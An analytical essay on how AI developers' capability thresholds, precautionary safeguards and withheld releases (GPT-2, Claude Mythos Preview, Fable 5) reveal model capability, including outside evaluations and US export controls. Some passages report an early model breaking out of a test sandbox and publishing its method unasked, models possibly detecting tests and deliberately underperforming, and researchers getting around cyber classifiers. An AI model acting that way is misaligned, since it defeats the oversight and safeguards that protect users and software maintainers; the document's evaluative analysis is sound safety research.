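### What precautionary safeguards show about capability

Safeguards are weaker evidence of a model's capability when developers add them as a precaution. In an example with invented numbers, 200 models are close to a capability threshold and 100 of them are over it. A developer who demands proof that a model is over the threshold before adding safeguards might add them to 60 of the models that are over it and 5 of the others, so 92% of the models with safeguards would be over the threshold. A developer who adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model is over the threshold might add them to 95 of the models that are over it and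 50 of the others, which would lower that share to 66%.

The cautious developer makes safer decisions, leaving 5 dangerous models without the stronger safeguards, while the developer who waits for proof leaves 40. Its decision to leave the safeguards off is also better evidence that a model isn't dangerous. In this example, 9% of its models without them are dangerous, compared with 30% for the other developer. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 may be better evidence about Sonnet 4 than its decision to apply ASL-3 is about Opus 4, provided the tests were good enough to detect a real danger.

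Although the developers applied the safeguards as a precaution, their decision suggests that Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were near the threshold, or at least that the developers' tests could no longer rule this out.

### How the policies have changed

Anthropic's policy was stricter in 2025 than it is now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the 2025 version matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not meet that standard. The company dropped the promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic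 said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but the change makes thresholds less useful to outsiders. They could use a threshold in the old policy to predict what Anthropic would do, but now they would also need to know what its competitors were doing.

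The biology threshold that Opus 4 might have reached is still in the policy. Anthropic had described the ASL-3 protections as a precaution it could remove, but now says it will maintain or improve them. A second threshold covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. Anthropic no longer organises its recommendations by safety level, and says it cannot specify in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

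OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, before it launched ChatGPT agent. It removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, leaving biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

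Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and places an alert threshold below each one, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. It added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had reached the full level. The separate alert gives outsiders slightly more information than a single threshold would, because it shows when a model is close to a critical level. In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation.

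### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, every other danger could arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, and automation could plausibly account for much of it.

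Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of normal progress in one. In its example of a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 9-fold increase in computing power. A developer that had doubled its rate of progress would achieve in one year the 81-fold increase that normally takes two. Anthropic compares progress with both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would otherwise expect.

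In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

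METR, which had struggled to measure Claude Mythos Preview, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August to examine the question. They held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

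The threshold falls within that interval, so the benchmark scores could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

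The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. But readers cannot check how METR arrived at the 80% because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

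Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires disclosing its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on its observations of current models.

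The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. It makes sense to act on expectations here because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is already months old. But outsiders cannot examine the forecasts, as Zinner points out. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

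This precaution differs in kind from the one in 2025, when Anthropic said only that it could not rule out having reached a threshold with Opus 4. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had reached one, but it based this on a forecast.

The determination also did not restrict access to any model. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and systematic checks of its models' behaviour, none of which limits who may use a model. Claude Fable 5.2 had gone on general release on 9 November, and vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. A developer can therefore announce that it has met one of its most serious thresholds without visibly changing who has access.

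### Saturated tests and company judgement

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The best task-based tests that Anthropic used for AI research are now saturated, according to a commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A saturated test can't show that a model is below a threshold, because a model just under the threshold and one far above it would both score near the maximum. Developers who apply safeguards unless they can rule out danger will then apply them more often, even if few of their models are dangerous.

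Anthropic has partly replaced such tests with surveys of its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its claim about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without them.

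In the autumn, METR collected self-reports from Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model. On average, they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Even if they were right, Anthropic would not be progressing 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast.

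The evidence is uncertain enough that conclusions depend heavily on who interprets it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. The public report's "not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore defensible, but it did not show readers how close the decision had been. METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

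Companies can limit what outside reviewers publish. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report, but it removed nothing. The redactions in METR's November assessment were much heavier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

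His second reason is a fair reason to keep some technical details secret, but a less persuasive one for withholding them from every independent expert. METR's access shows that Anthropic can share such evidence without publishing it.

Safeguards also need outside checks, because a developer can correctly decide that a model needs stronger safeguards and still fail to apply them fully. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the commentary on its risk report, this led the company to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

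### Pressure to release

The people who judge whether a model has reached a threshold work for the company that earns money by releasing it. In the November filing where Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, it also offered shares at $70 to $78. The top of that range would value the company at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly.

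Commercial pressure can lead a company to understate what its models can do, but it also gives Anthropic reasons to declare the threshold met. Investors may welcome news that AI is speeding up research, and a company that fails to warn them of a known risk can face lawsuits. Precautionary safeguards are also commercially convenient, because they let a developer release a model on schedule without first finding out how dangerous it is. However, classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests.

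Amodei has answered critics who doubt that Anthropic would put safety ahead of growth. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Amodei pointed to choices that had lost the company money or influence, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests, the delay of Mythos and support for SB 53. Amodei conceded that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. The critics' list included the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei's examples are good evidence that the company gives up some money or influence for safety, but the old commitment covered a much larger sacrifice, which was stopping while competitors continued.

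### Models that behave differently when tested

All of these decisions assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. If a model deliberately failed a biology test, its developer could rule out a real danger.

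Testers have some ways to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A developer can also train a copy of the model to do as well as possible on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing its weights.

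Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if what the model writes reflects how it reaches its answers. The checks are also harder to trust when AI systems carry them out. Anthropic's policy says AI may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. The company's August report already includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments.

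## Models withheld by their developers: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also withhold a model when neither the law nor its own policy requires it to. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019, as did Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies cited danger, and in both cases critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had only a general worry about what people might do with convincing machine-written text, whereas Anthropic had working attacks on widely used software. Outsiders have since tested some of Anthropic's claims.

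### GPT-2 and the worry about fake text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, using text from about eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs, and one well-known sample describes English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI initially released only a much smaller version because, it said, people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI had no trial results showing that GPT-2 made any of this easier, and it called the decision an experiment.

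OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime, OpenAI and outside researchers studied the risks. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since anyone could already get text almost as credible from the August version. This argument about uplift is sound for a single release, but small increases can add up over many releases.

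OpenAI also trained a classifier that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but did not think it was accurate enough to use alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 articles are machine-written, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag nine or ten machine-written articles and about 50 human ones, so roughly five of every six flagged articles would be human-written. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This showed that such misuse was possible, but did not show that anyone was attempting it.

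OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce its work. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates from Brown University, published a replica of the full-size GPT-2. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Withholding the original had delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. It looks more likely that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous than that the delay had helped people prepare, because a comparable model had been public for more than two months without any known wave of abuse.

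### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview concern its ability to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses such a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found flaws unknown to the software's makers, and written exploits for them, in every major operating system and web browser.

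Their method needed little human effort. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about one paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

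One of the bugs was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they send each other, and OpenBSD compared these numbers by subtracting one from another, but it didn't check one that an attacker could supply. If that number was about 2^31 away from the expected range, the subtraction overflowed, and the number seemed to be below one limit and above another at the same time. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in a list and tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, which crashed the machine. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

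Anthropic tested how often Mythos Preview and its predecessors could turn known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that almost all of those 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed these two flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Overall, it exploited four separate flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer.

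Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to produce an attack overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. The biology trials looked for this sort of uplift, but this is an anecdote, not a controlled trial.

The model found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers who share a server, but could not write a working exploit for it. An early version broke out of a test sandbox after a simulated user told it to try, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. But when an outside tester put a pre-release version in a properly configured sandbox with current patches, the model found no new way to escape.

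Outsiders could check few of the claims in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe those. Instead, it published hashes of its reports, which are short codes computed from a document. A hash does not reveal the document, but once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that report in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the program's maintainers about the flaw.

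Anthropic also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues projected from this that more than a thousand further flaws were critical. Since Anthropic sent contractors the most severe bugs first, the model's ratings may be less reliable for the rest.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to eventually offer models of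 that class to everyone, after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

The terms allowed partners to use Claude Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for misuse, such as building a computer worm, but did not block anything, because blocking would have interfered with legitimate security work. The program's safety therefore depended mostly on whom Anthropic let in. In late April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorized access, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

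The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy played no part in the decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require it. Anthropic even thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of biological weapon would remain low if it released the model to everyone. Someone who followed only the formal thresholds would therefore not have foreseen the company's most restrictive release decision up to that point.

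A limited release of this kind helps only if defenders repair the flaws before attackers get a similar model. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking and patching them as the new bottleneck. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. AISI found that a leading open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, defenders had until sometime between August and November 2026. GPT-2's six-month delay was about as long, but OpenAI had no list of repairs for others to make during it.

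In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. In October, it moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a broader scheme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

### Independent tests

UK AISI tested the model in two ways. The simpler tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

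The harder test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never finished. Neither network had active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. UK AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

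These tests support a large part of Anthropic's claim, but they start from systems that UK AISI had deliberately made vulnerable. Finding new flaws in carefully tested software is a different skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a different conclusion about each skill.

Epoch AI found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The jump looked smaller on general software tasks. Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, read METR's results as modestly above trend at the 80% success level, the level at which METR could still measure the model well.

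Epoch AI was unsure how much the search for software flaws had changed in practice. Together, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of funding for this work, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large program.

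A test on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, came close to a controlled comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. But curl may have few serious flaws left after so much searching, so the result doesn't show that the model adds little elsewhere.

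In one of Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which neither older model did. This suggests a real gain in finding flaws as well, but the budgets were unequal if one model costs more to run.

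Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, which can save defenders a lot of work. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.

### GPT-5.5 on the same tasks

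OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview but, unlike Anthropic, gave the public access to a version with safeguards. On 7 May, it began offering a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). A month earlier, a source had told Axios that OpenAI would release a model similar to Mythos only to a small set of companies (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

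The two models have taken several of the same tests. Some results come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview. The exploit-writing result comes from *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark that gave models two hours to turn each of 898 real flaws into a working attack.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 (first version), 6 of 10 (newer) | 3 of 10 |
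| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | none (first version), 3 of 10 (newer) | 0 of 10 |
| UK AISI's six longest single tasks, with 2.5 million tokens | solved all six every time | solved five of six every time |
| ExploitGym, successful exploits | 157 | 120 |
| Months ahead of Epoch AI's trend | 7 (3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Access in May 2026 | about 50 selected organisations | general public, with safeguards |

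On UK AISI's first network, GPT-5.5 tied with the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version did better, but ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference. If two models each had a 45% chance of completing an attack, their totals in ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. UK AISI's shorter tasks were nearly saturated. Epoch AI thinks saturated tests are one reason people believed the two models were equal. Another is that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

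Harder exploit tests show a clearer gap. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded 31% more often than GPT-5.5, while Opus 4.6 had only 15 successes. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full attack. Assuming 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the usable flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 21%. These figures are for software with its standard defences switched off. With the defences on, success rates dropped substantially, though not to zero.

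*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a wider gap on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview was able to run any code it chose in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same setup, though one did so twice with specialised tools. Anthropic, where Cheng and colleagues work, tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd verified the results. Cheng and colleagues named the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for the limited release. Both benchmarks appeared after Anthropic made that decision, so they were not the basis for it, though they can confirm its judgement.

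Mythos Preview was therefore probably the stronger model, but by much less than the difference in access suggests. Anthropic's decision shows roughly where its threshold for withholding a model was in April 2026. It is poor evidence that other companies' models were below that threshold, because those companies set their own.

GPT-5.5's release does not show that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview too. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, while Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview with nothing blocked. Some sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch, but that is better evidence about a slightly weaker model with safeguards than about a stronger one without them.

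### The White House objection

On 29 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), officials had security concerns and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model.

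The report relies on anonymous sources, but more than one news organisation had them. An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic did not deny it. A spokesperson said the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", in a statement quoted in Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic was then in court over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, so it had reason to avoid another public dispute.

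Five weeks after the objection, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had first proposed, and said it had worked closely with the US government beforehand. The reason officials changed their minds is not public. Anthropic decided on the limited release by itself, but the government may have kept it narrower than Anthropic wanted for a few weeks in spring, which makes Mythos Preview a less clear case of a developer's own choice than GPT-2.

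### Publicity and computing capacity

Critics of the release had two other explanations for it, one of which was publicity. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes a commentator who said the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. The commentator accepted some of the results but asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped.

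Carlini and colleagues had conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, and offered the hashes as a partial answer. The later tests are better evidence, because independent testers did not find the ordinary model they should have found if the announcement had been mostly advertising. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, though its doubts about finding flaws suggest that Anthropic's talk of a leap was too broad. Good test results also do not show that publicity played no part, since a company can benefit from publicity about a real danger.

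The other explanation was that Anthropic didn't have enough computers to serve the model to everyone. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told its investors this. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI was Anthropic's closest rival and was talking to people whose money it wanted. Stronger evidence comes from leaked Anthropic text, which said the model had to become "much more efficient" before a general release, according to Smith's *Anthropic's Next Flagship Claude Mythos Delayed by Compute Intensity, 'Spud' Expected First*, an AI-generated news article. The high price also fits a model that was expensive to run.

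Anthropic replied in the same statement to Axios that "compute is not a constraint". But it was answering a question about adding 70 organisations, and it could have had plenty of compute for 120 customers and far too little for millions. The $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens at the listed prices, which shows that Anthropic had some capacity to give away but not that it could have served the public.

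Events in June fit both the danger and the capacity explanations. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such capabilities generally. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. (Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, is a later model than Mythos Preview, though some accounts confuse the two.) According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Fable passed some requests to a weaker Opus model, and an Anthropic executive admitted that it might at first block harmless ones. The release is easier to reconcile with the 2 June statement if Anthropic meant that it could not yet block dangerous requests without also blocking useful ones, and then decided to accept blocking some useful ones.

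But Fable 5 also cost $10 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, and The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that large new computing deals had made the release possible. Safeguards, cheaper operation and more computers arrived at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the release date which of them Anthropic had been waiting for.

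Other evidence could help test Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview. The 135-day disclosure period for flaws it had reported to maintainers by 7 April had ended by 20 August, so anyone can check whether the company published the reports and whether the flaws were as serious as it said. Giving an older model the same code and the same budget would show how much of the surge in discoveries came from Mythos Preview and how much from the amount spent. Only Anthropic has the records that would show whether it had the capacity to release the model publicly, such as its March 2026 estimate of how many users it could serve. If it had the capacity, it gave up revenue because of the danger, which would be strong evidence that it believed its own warnings. Otherwise, it lost almost no revenue by withholding the model, and the test results would be the only support for the warnings.

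## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut down both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5. The filter changed which requests Fable 5 would answer but did not change the underlying model's abilities. The episode is therefore better evidence about the model's safeguards and how little officials trusted Anthropic than about the model's capabilities.

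### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also flag attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to the Project Glasswing partners, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anyone who could reliably get past Fable's cyber classifiers would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

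Anthropic had tested the classifiers before the launch. On a set of hacking tasks where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable made no progress. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and found none, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

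### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's cyber safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the government almost by accident when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

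Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a strong financial reason to keep quiet. That makes its concern more credible. But the concern applied to every leading model, so it is a weak argument for restricting only Anthropic's.

At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told, without further details, that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat".

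The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in Dawn (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics.

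### How a nationality rule became a shutdown for everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls, which cover information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An American company that showed controlled chip designs to a German engineer in Texas, for example, would therefore be exporting them to Germany. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

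BIS usually sets licence requirements through public rules, but it can also impose one privately and immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it required a licence for every foreign national in the world.

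Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One comes from a regulation about military-intelligence uses of American products. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the second power before.

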